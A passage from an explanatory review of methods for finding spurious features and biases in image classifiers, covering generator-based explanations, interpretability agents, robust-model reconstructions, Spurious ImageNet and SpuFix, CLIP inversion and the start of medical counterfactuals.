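| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 |

Almost all of DEXTER's improvement over the class name is in the classes with spurious features, as one would expect if the extra words supply surroundings that the classifier needs, such as water around a snorkel. The words might also help Stable Diffusion draw a better snorkel. Greater length doesn't explain the improvement, since ChatGPT's descriptions did no better than the class name. But there were only 15 classes, and the results varied enormously between them, with standard deviations of 31 images for DEXTER and 39 for the class name.

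The search can also end at a word that is correct but useless for debugging. In one run for the class "patio", the chosen word changed from "head" and "book" to "house" and "courtyard", then to "terrace" and finally "patio". All five of the most important units for this class are spurious, but a developer would not learn that from the word "patio".

### How far to trust the reports

A language model's report may include cues that the classifier does not use. To check for this, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each of the 30 classes' reports to the class name in the prompt. On average, the classifier then assigned 81.1 out of 100 images to the class, up from 64.7, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 7 to 25 images. The number rose for 20 classes and fell for three; in the other seven it was already 100. "Miniskirt" gained 81 images. "Rifle"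 lost 17 when the prompt mentioned people in dark clothing, which suggests that the language model had misidentified what the classifier relies on.

They also tried starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The results were as good as before, at 65.3 for the spurious classes and 88.4 for the core classes, so the search recovers from a bad starting word. However, this does not test for bias in Stable Diffusion, because it generated the images in both conditions.

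A more direct test used a classifier with a known bias. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a network to tell faces of people in their twenties from those of people in their fifties, using photographs in which men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older. They trained another network on balanced data. For the biased network, the report on the younger class mentioned the excess of men, but only as a slight tendency, and after possible biases in skin tone and facial features. The report on the older class named the predominance of women, together with light skin and youthful looks. Both reports on the balanced network concluded that it was not biased.

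The reports therefore included the planted fault and others that nobody had planted. The photographs came from a dataset balanced across seven demographic groups, so some of the remarks about skin tone may describe how Stable Diffusion draws faces rather than the classifier. A developer who didn't know which fault was planted would have had several possible faults to check.

In the first part of a two-part user study, 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said what a generated image had in common with a real photograph, on which a heat map marked the area that activated the unit. They chose shared meaning or context more often for DEXTER's images, and shape, colour or texture more often for DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER's. The difference between the two sets of answers was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.032).

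In the second part, the workers gave the four reports on the age classifiers an average rating of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. They already knew which classifier had the gender bias. The ratings show that people found the reports clear and consistent with that fact, but checking a report against a known bias is easier than using it to identify an unknown fault.

### What the words contribute to a repair

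DEXTER's words are most informative on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For landbirds it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", all of which describe the background rather than the bird. On CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the classifier had to recognise blonde hair. Few of the blonde people in the training data were men, and DEXTER's words for "blonde" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

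Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training photographs. They used CLIP to compare each photograph with the words for both classes, and if a waterbird photograph was closer to the landbird words, they put it in the group "waterbird on land". They retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives most weight to the group with the highest loss.

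The table compares the results, in percentages, with those of other methods for dealing with neglected groups. LfF, GEORGE, JTT and CNC use the errors, predictions or activations of a first model. LADDER uses a language model to form hypotheses from uncertain predictions, and B2T extracts keywords from captions of misclassified photographs.

| Method | CelebA: worst group / average | Waterbirds: worst group / average |
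|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.7 / 94.9 | 62.6 / 97.3 |
| LfF | 77.2 / 85.1 | 78.0 / 91.2 |
| GEORGE | 54.9 / 94.6 | 76.2 / 95.7 |
| JTT | 81.5 / 88.1 | 83.8 / 89.3 |
| CNC | 88.8 / 89.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 |
| LADDER | 89.2 / 89.8 | 92.4 / 93.1 |
| DRO with groups from B2T | 90.4 / 93.2 | 90.7 / 92.1 |
| DRO with hand-labelled groups | 90.0 / 93.3 | 89.9 / 91.5 |
| DRO with groups from DEXTER | 91.3 / 91.7 | 90.5 / 92.0 |

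DEXTER's groups worked about as well as hand-labelled groups. But three ways of forming the groups led to nearly the same worst-group accuracy, so most of the improvement probably comes from DRO. Other repair methods need different information, and some need no groups.

Only DEXTER's search for words works without data, although Carnemolla and colleagues describe the method as data-free. Sorting and retraining require the photographs and their class labels. A developer who has those can also use B2T, which did equally well without generating any images. DEXTER's advantage is for someone who has the trained classifier but not the data, and that person can read the words but can't carry out this repair.

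### Agents that test their own hypotheses

DEXTER reports what a search has found but does not investigate the finding further, which an agent can do. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides on the next experiment.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built from the language model GPT-4V. To explain a unit, MAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, generate new images with Stable Diffusion, and edit existing ones. If a unit responds to a bow tie on a dog, for example, MAIA can generate an image of a child wearing a bow tie and test whether the unit still responds. MAIA can also use a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the results. This copy isn't given the current hypothesis, so its description is less likely to be biased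 towards confirming it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. For a quarter of the units, human experts also wrote descriptions, using the same tools. To score a description, GPT-4 searched a pool of prompts based on all the competing descriptions and selected seven that should activate the unit and seven that should not. The image generator DALL-E 3 then produced images from the selected prompts. MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' responses to these images better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that uses only a fixed set of photographs, and often as well as the experts' descriptions. Still, the researchers found that MAIA needed human guidance, because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images.

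*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a check for this problem. Its agent, SAIA, runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looks for things that a classifier relies on besides the object itself. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes prompts for 20 images that include the object, ten that should get high scores and ten that should get low scores. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a model gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. The highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so SAIA revised the hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and a run with the maximum of ten cost about $3.

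To test SAIA on known faults, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each from an object detector and a second detector for an attribute such as "beach". A model lowered its score if the object was present without the attribute. Each model had a single clean fault that somebody had already put into words, unlike a trained classifier that has picked up a shortcut. This probably made the task easier than a real audit.

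SAIA's descriptions became more accurate with each round, and their scores approached that of the true description. The scoring closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which gives SAIA an advantage over agents without such a test. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the faults were strong, it picked SAIA's description over those of the other methods in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

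Two-part faults were harder to identify. When a model required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA identified both in four of five cases, while an agent like MAIA did so in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA identified both in only one of five. For the bench model, SAIA settled on traditional park benches in natural settings. These agents used language models that have since been superseded, so agents using newer models may well do better.

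Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two existing models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and scientists by a traditional laboratory, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and on the viewing angle to detect bikers. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the models' average scores for photographs with the attribute, then for those without it.

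| Object and model | Generated images: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass, CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker, YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction on real photographs, but their sizes change a lot. The effect for wine glasses nearly disappears, while the effect for bikers grows from 0.03 to 0.15. Generated images seem to be a better guide to which attributes matter than to how much they matter. The real photographs may also differ in other ways, for instance if pedestrians away from a crosswalk are smaller or partly hidden.

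### Is it the classifier or the generator?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide a formula that makes the generator's share of the result explicit. They argue that the explanation of a unit should be a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the unit's response to it, the distribution they want is

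q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

β controls how much weight the response gets. Among all distributions with the same average response, this one is closest to p, the distribution of natural images. In practice nobody knows p, so a diffusion model has to replace it, and the model's biases enter the result as a multiplicative factor.

An example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Of every 100 images a generator draws without guidance, nine show a dumbbell in a hand, one shows a dumbbell on the floor, and 90 show no dumbbell. β is 0.69, so each extra point of class score doubles an image's weight. Classifier A gives every image with a dumbbell 3 points. Classifier B has learned a shortcut and gives 5 points if the dumbbell is in a hand but 3 if it is on the floor. Both classifiers give 0 points to images without a dumbbell.

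| Image | No guidance | Guided by A | Guided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 9 | 9 × 8 = 72 | 9 × 32 = 288 |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| No dumbbell | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Dumbbell images that show a hand | 90% | 90% | 97% |

Classifier A is sound, but nine out of ten of its dumbbell images show a hand. A developer who looks at ten images from each classifier could hardly tell them apart. The difference becomes clear only in comparison with the unguided generator, whose ratio of hands to floors is 9 to 1. That ratio stays the same with classifier A but rises to 36 to 1 with classifier B. Dividing 36 by 9 removes the generator's preference and leaves 4, which is the effect of the two extra points. A generator also can't draw what it never learned, because if p is zero for dumbbells on the floor, the formula makes q zero as well, whatever the classifier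 does.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, approximates this distribution by nudging a diffusion model toward a higher response at each denoising step. They tested it on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, but did not look for spurious correlations. They visualised features rather than single units. Each feature is a combination of units that a separate network had learned to extract from one layer. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly the images for each of 100 features showed a common concept. Their individual averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.6 for EnergyDPS, 1.0 to 2.8 for MACO (the method with fixed wave magnitudes), and 1.3 to 2.2 for DiffExplainer.

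When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They take this as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But the faces-only model still scored higher than MACO, which uses no generator and scored 0.42. Developers therefore can't use image-quality scores to tell whether a generator is suitable.

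Prompts made of words are also limited because a feature may respond to something that has no name. For one feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns, DEXTER's images produced a response of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. This was a single feature, and Carnemolla and colleagues designed DEXTER mainly for classes. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's response almost constant while pushing the images toward a description of a shark. The images changed drastically, so a strong response doesn't show that everything in an image contributes to that response.

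Their results also suggest that a developer should look at more than the strongest responses. For one feature, images with a moderate response showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Images with the highest responses always showed a prominent tennis ball, in varied surroundings. A search for the maximum would have shown the ball but might have missed the court, which could be a spurious feature.

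The simplest control is to run the same generator without the classifier, using only the class name, and count how often the suspected feature appears. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when given a prompt for a person wearing a tie. They then tested SAIA on a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, and changed the prompts so that the share of men ranged from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the fault every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator had the same bias towards men as the detector. If every generated tie is on a man, the images can't show whether the detector responds differently to ties on women. The remedy is to prompt explicitly for the missing case, here a woman wearing a tie, or to edit it into a photograph.

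DEXTER's test of report cues would be more convincing if it also ran the same prompts or images through a second classifier, keeping the generator constant. Suppose adding "water" to the prompt raises the number of recognised snorkels from 40 to 80 for the suspect classifier, and from 45 to 85 for one trained on snorkels without any background. Because the increase is the same for both, Stable Diffusion probably draws better snorkels when the prompt mentions water. If the second classifier instead stays at 45, the suspect classifier probably relies on the water.

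The choice of the second classifier matters. Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER on four ImageNet classifiers, and it flagged the class "jeep" as biased in an ordinary network but not in its adversarially robust version. The generator was the same, which suggests that the difference comes from the networks. DEXTER flagged "baseball player" as biased in all four, which the researchers attribute to the dataset. But Stable Diffusion may also tend to draw baseball players on a field, and comparing classifiers trained on the same photographs can't show which explanation is right. Testing that would require a classifier trained on data without the correlation, like the one the researchers trained on balanced faces, or real photographs of baseball players away from a field.

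## What spurious features have been found in ImageNet classifiers and CLIP?

The largest searches for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers did not use a generator, which makes reconstructions easier to read but adds its own content. Researchers computed images from an adversarially robust model, which gives readable results without an image prior, and then used photographs to check whether ordinary classifiers rely on the same features.

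### Why robust models give readable images

Standard training reduces a network's average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after the most damaging small change to each photograph. It looks for the weights θ with the lowest average value of

max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss for a photograph x with label y, δ is a change to the pixels, and ε limits its size.

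Suppose a fine pattern that people can't see has a strength of 0.01 in photographs of hummingbirds and −0.01 in all others. If a network gives the pattern a weight of 100, the pattern adds one point to the "hummingbird" score for hummingbird photographs and subtracts one for the rest. But changing the pattern by 0.05 shifts the score by five points, so adversarial training pushes the weight down. Now suppose a bird feeder has a strength of 1 where it appears and 0 elsewhere. With a weight of 2, the same change of 0.05 shifts the score by only 0.1, so the network can keep using the feeder. Adversarial training therefore removes many of the invisible patterns that spoil reconstructions made by free search, but shortcuts based on visible objects can remain.

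Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. They altered one photograph so that its activations just before the class scores would match those of a second photograph. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the first photograph even though the activations nearly matched, whereas with the robust network it looked like the second. They also altered images to maximise the activation of single units, without a smoothness penalty or random shifts. In the robust network, maximising a unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern.

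Robust networks are less accurate. One robust ResNet-50 that researchers later used to look for spurious features classified 57.4% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2% for a standard one. Few developers would deploy the robust network, so a fault it reveals matters mainly if other classifiers share it.

### Amplifying a feature to explain errors

The search can also start from a photograph that already activates the unit. Engstrom and colleagues stopped the search once the chosen unit responded more strongly than all the others, which preserved the original scene while adding features such as stripes or red limbs. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, call this kind of search a feature attack. Singla and Feizi used one to show that a unit responded to the wires in a photograph, not the cougar.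 Another unit's heat maps covered a monkey's body, tail or face in different photographs, but the feature attacks amplified the limbs and tails.

Singla and colleagues included feature attacks in Barlow, a method for describing where a classifier fails. The classifier does not need to be robust, because Barlow uses a robust model only to supply a set of visual features.

1. The developer picks a group of photographs, such as all those labelled "purse" or all those that the classifier calls "purse".
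2. The program records how strongly each photograph activates the 2,048 units in the robust model's second-to-last layer. It keeps the 20 units that tell most about whether the classifier was wrong.
3. It fits a small decision tree, which divides the photographs by thresholds on those units and tries to separate errors from correct predictions.
4. For each unit in the tree, a person looks at the photographs that activate it most, together with their heat maps and feature attacks.

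A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of the purses in the training set. Heat maps and feature attacks indicated that one of its units responded to buckles. Among the purses that activated this unit only weakly, the error rate was 42%, and these accounted for 64% of all the purse errors. The error rate for the other purses was therefore about 21%. Of the photographs that the network labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", 21% showed something else, and this rose to 32% when the unit for dog collars responded weakly. For monasteries, missing greenery raised the error rate by 25 percentage points.

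A buckle is arguably part of a purse, so Singla and colleagues describe it as an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious one. The tree also shows only a correlation, since purses without buckles might be harder to recognise for some other reason, such as an unusual shape.

Singla and colleagues gave the method to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each examined two groups of photographs. All 14 could describe the features in at least one group, and 10 could in both. One participant noticed that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. Some others struggled when a feature seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires, and wanted more than five examples. The study had no list of true faults, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions were right.

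Barlow also needs the network to make errors. If nearly all the photographs of hummingbirds contain feeders, a network that relies on the feeder won't produce a cluster of errors for Barlow to explain.

### Labelling units as core or spurious

Singla and Feizi chose units by how much each contributes to a class score, whether or not the prediction is correct. To calculate a unit's contribution, they averaged its response over the training photographs that the robust model assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the unit's weight in the class score. They kept the five units with the largest contributions for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

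For each pair, online workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, with heat maps and feature attacks. Next to these were a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. The workers had to say whether the unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. Five people judged each pair. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. This happened for 160 pairs, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. (*DiG-IN* and DEXTER later took test cases from an extended version of these labels.)

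Singla and Feizi labeled the remaining photographs without having workers inspect each one. For each pair, they took the 65 photographs of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class, and assumed that the unit's heat map marked the same feature in all of them. To check this, they showed workers the five strongest and five weakest of the 65. In 152 of the 160 spurious cases, most workers said the heat maps highlighted the same feature. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 photographs with approximate masks for core and spurious features.

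The masks made it possible to damage one feature at a time. Singla and Feizi computed

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where z is random noise, m is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. At σ = 0.25, the noise is weak enough for a person to recognise the content. The table shows how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost on each set of 65 photographs.

| Class | Damaged spurious feature | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Net loss, out of 65 photographs |
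|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Keys | 46 | 30 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 42 | 27 |
| Plate | Food | 32 | 21 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 22 | 14 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 22 | 14 |

The most striking case is the drake, a male duck, which the network recognised in 95.4% of photographs without added noise. Noise on core features such as the head lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, whereas noise on either of two spurious features, one of them the water, lowered it by more than 41. Across the whole dataset, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious features as on core features.

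These numbers should be read with some caution. The masks are approximate, so noise meant for the keys may also reach the space bar. Singla and Feizi checked that differences in the total amount of noise did not explain their results, but noise also adds a pattern of its own. Even a perfect mask would show only that the network needs the food to recognise the plate, not that it labels food without a plate as "plate".

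### Photographs without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for this second kind of failure. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Their method, neural PCA, searches for combinations of units instead of single units.

For a given class, let ψ(x) be the list of contributions that the units make to the class score for photograph x, each one a unit's response times its weight. Let ψ̄ be the average of this list over the training photographs of the class. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the photographs differ most from this average. The contribution of component l to the class score is

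αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

The second factor measures how far the photograph is from the average along vₗ. The first factor, the sum of the entries of vₗ, converts that distance into a change in class score. Adding all the αₗ to the average score of the class gives the photograph's score exactly.

Suppose there are only two units, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph with a feeder has contributions 3 and 4 points above average. The distance along v₁ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, so α₁ = 5 × 1.4 = 7. The other direction, (0.8, −0.6), gives zero. A single component accounts for all seven extra points, although they are spread over two units. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and part of one in another 15%, and such a subgroup can produce its own component.

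To visualise a component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to maximise αₗ. This again requires a robust model. They chose grey because it contains nothing for the network to amplify. A feature attack on a photograph of a feeder will show a feeder, but if a feeder appears without a bird in an image that started as plain grey, it must have come from the network.

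They computed these images for the 128 components with the most variation in each class. From these they kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest probability. A machine-learning researcher then marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the reconstruction mainly showed something that did not belong to the class;
- the five training photographs with the highest αₗ all showed the same thing;
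- the heat maps mostly lay outside the class object.

Choosing the spurious components took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious components in 230 classes remained. For hummingbirds, the reconstruction showed a feeder but no bird.

To test the components on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by αₗ. For each class they examined this way, they found between 77 and 179 photographs near the top that contained the spurious feature but not the object, and that the robust model and three standard classifiers all assigned to the class. The classifiers labeled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus and other plants "koala", and fountains with a jet of water "fireboat". Some of the photographs labeled "hummingbird"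 showed bees on the feeder, even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

These photographs are stronger evidence than the noise test because they are unaltered, and a feeder without a hummingbird is an ordinary subject. All four classifiers made the same mistake, which suggests that the problem comes from the training data rather than from one network. But the researchers kept only photographs that all four got wrong, so the result shows that such errors exist, not how common they are.

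A smaller test in the supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* gives a rough idea of how often a spurious feature leads to the associated label. For each of three classes, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs of the feature without using a network to select them. The robust model labelled six of ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten scenes with buildings or canals "gondola", and seven of ten US flags "flagpole".

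### How many classifiers share the faults?

Neuhaus and colleagues built a larger test, Spurious ImageNet, by selecting 100 of the spurious features, each from a different class, and collecting 75 photographs for each. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the spurious feature but not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers predicted the class. For example, the dataset includes photographs without a dumbbell that several networks classify as "dumbbell".

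The score for each class is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores spurious features should reach 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed a correction, SpuFix, that leaves the weights alone. It changes the class score f(x) to

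f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

where the sum covers the spurious components of the class. In the example with two units, this removes the seven points that the feeder added. To correct a different classifier, the program looks for the direction in that classifier's contributions that varies most closely with αₗ over the training photographs of the class. It then subtracts the contribution along that direction whenever it is positive.

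The table shows some of the results. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and LAION-2B is a very large set of captioned images from the web.

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy: original / SpuFix | Mean AUC: original / SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% / 56.8% | 0.630 / 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% / 82.8% | 0.748 / 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% / 84.8% | 0.803 / 0.819 |
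| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.882 / 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% / 87.0% | 0.910 / 0.913 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% / 88.2% | 0.912 / 0.914 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% / 88.6% | 0.921 / 0.927 |

More training data helped, partly because feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 when trained on ImageNet-21k alone, but further training on ImageNet lowered its score to 0.910. A good average can also hide low scores on individual classes, and even networks with the extra training data scored as low as 0.5 on some, such as "flagpole" and "bakery".

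SpuFix greatly improved the robust model, from which the components came, with gains in 95 of the 100 classes. The AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The initial value means that the network usually gave storefronts a higher "bookshop" probability than real bookshops. On most of the other networks, the average gain was small. Some of the improvement may come from using αₗ both to select the photographs and to determine the correction. The 30 photographs collected without a network avoid this problem. On these, SpuFix reduced the errors from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole".

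### How much did the reconstructions contribute?

Much of this work did not depend on reconstructions. Salient ImageNet selected photographs by the units' responses and took the masks from heat maps. The feature attacks only helped workers decide what a unit responded to. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, workers on a later extension to all 1,000 classes mainly judged the heat maps, and the feature attacks mattered only when the heat maps were inconclusive.

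Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and the top-ranked training photographs are in principle enough to identify spurious features. They found the reconstruction most useful for judging how harmful a feature is. Training photographs can't easily show this, because nearly all of them contain the object. The grey-image reconstruction can show the feeder alone, and the network's probability for that image predicts how it might classify a real feeder. That probability also reduced the number of components a person had to inspect from 128 to ten. Photographs from OpenImages then confirmed the prediction, and SpuFix needed only the components and the human labels.

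Switching from units to components also helped find spurious features that had been missed. The extension of Salient ImageNet, which used units, reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The top units for a class often responded to very similar photographs, whereas the components have to differ from one another. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed this for the hummingbird by computing components from the same robust model the earlier team had used. Still, the earlier team marked more features as spurious overall (630 units in 357 classes), because it did not require a feature to appear on its own in a reconstruction.

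Singla and colleagues asked online workers which view was most useful. In nearly 6,000 answers about 1,200 features, the workers chose the heat maps 43% of the time, the feature attacks 18%, both together 32%, and neither 7%. Half of the answers therefore included feature attacks, but these are opinions about usefulness. A direct test would have people label the same components with and without the reconstructions, and would then count how many of their labels real photographs confirm.

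### A map that led to a baseball

In one project, the reconstructions came first. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, had learned. They ran one million training photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They arranged these activations on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They then averaged the activations in each cell and used feature inversion to compute an image from the average. Each cell also shows the class whose score its average activations raise most.

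The map can be restricted to two classes, with its cells arranged by which class they support. In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the images on the shark's side resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They also found that features of steam locomotives supported "scuba diver", apparently because the network used them to detect air tanks, and that noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan".

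Only the noodles are a spurious feature in the usual sense, and Carter and colleagues suspect that noodles appeared more often in woks in the training photographs. Baseballs don't accompany sharks, but the network appears to use one feature for two things that look alike. Someone who searched only for objects that often appear together would not think to test baseballs with sharks.

Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or one in two with the best corner and size for each. Some of these changes could occur because the patch covers the original object, so they compared each patch with one of random noise. They tested only one network, and the examples are the successful ones; they note that not every comparison reveals such a patch.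 The atlas averages activations from training photographs, so it can't show anything that those photographs did not activate.

### Inverting CLIP

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It compares an image with a text by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a developer can invert any phrase. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from noise and searched for the image x with the highest value of

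cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − αTV(x) − β‖x‖₁

V and T are the image and text networks, p is the phrase, and cos measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. At each step, A randomly shifts, rotates, rescales or recolours the image. TV is total variation, and the last term penalises large pixel values.

Kazemi and colleagues used one CLIP model to make 100 images for each of several phrases, and a second to classify the people in them as men or women. For "A successful student in university", 98 of the images were classified as men. Firefighters, mechanics and construction workers were also almost always classified as men, and nurses, midwives and kindergarten teachers were always classified as women. People with low-paying jobs and criminals were classified as men just as often as successful people, which suggests a general preference for men rather than a specific link between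 men and success. When the phrase specified a gender, the classification matched it for over 99% of the images, so the second model could apparently recognise what the images showed, though it might still share the first model's bias in unclear cases.

Some harmless phrases produced sexual images. An automatic filter flagged three inversions of "a beautiful landscape". With OpenAI's original CLIP, it also flagged between 9 and 94 of every 100 images for the names of five female celebrities, and between 7 and 22 for those of four male actors. For four of the five women, the number fell sharply when Kazemi and colleagues used a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B. This suggests that the training data matters, which is useful to know because OpenAI has not published the data for its model.

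Kazemi and colleagues warn that these associations may not appear in ordinary use of CLIP. Their images show what can produce a matching embedding, but the researchers did not test whether, for example, CLIP ranks photographs of male students above equally good photographs of female students. The inversions therefore provide hypotheses about CLIP that still need testing, as the feeder hypothesis did before anyone collected photographs of feeders without birds.

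### Newer tests of the same faults

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested several CLIP models on 50 of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found, and on others they found themselves. CLIP separated real examples from misleading photographs better when it compared images with class names than when the researchers trained a simple classifier on its image embeddings, probably because the classifier learned ImageNet's correlations. Fine-tuning on ImageNet had similarly lowered the AUC of ConvNeXt-L. Larger CLIP models did better but still made errors.

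They searched without reconstructions, splitting CLIP's image embeddings into thousands of components and calculating how much each contributed to a match. They then flagged components whose contribution was unusually large for photographs outside the class. When they inspected these, they found 57 spurious correlations. They also found 76 cases in which a word had two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine. CLIP handled these words worse than the trained classifiers did.

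*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a case in which CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima et al. (2025) found that most of the pretrained ImageNet models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. Existing methods for reducing this reliance helped little in those conditions.

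Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared CLIP-like models that differed only in size. The larger ones were on average 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Dreyer and colleagues instead saw improvement in larger models, perhaps because their photographs mostly tested one misleading feature at a time.

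## What have edited images revealed about medical classifiers?

Shortcuts in medical classifiers are harder to spot than a bird feeder in a hummingbird photo, because they may be features such as the exposure of an X-ray or the tint of a skin photograph. These features cover the whole image, so a saliency map can't outline them. Medical researchers have therefore often made counterfactual images from real scans and asked experts what changed.

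### What the edit has to achieve

The edit has to reach the other prediction, stay close to the original and look like a real scan. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, define counterfactuals by these three goals. In general form, the search looks for the image x′ with the lowest value of

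L(x′, t) + λ d(x, x′) + μ R(x′)

L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, which is low when the classifier confidently assigns x′ to that class. d is the distance between x′ and the original scan x, R penalizes x′ for looking unlike a real scan, and λ and μ weight the last two terms.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier reports lung disease when o + 3m is above 2. The variable o measures how cloudy the lungs are, and m is 0 if the X-ray has hospital A's text marker and 1 if it has hospital B's. The original X-ray comes from hospital A and shows clear lungs, so o and m are both 0. The table compares three edits that change the prediction.

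| Edit | Score | Distance | Could it be a real X-ray? |
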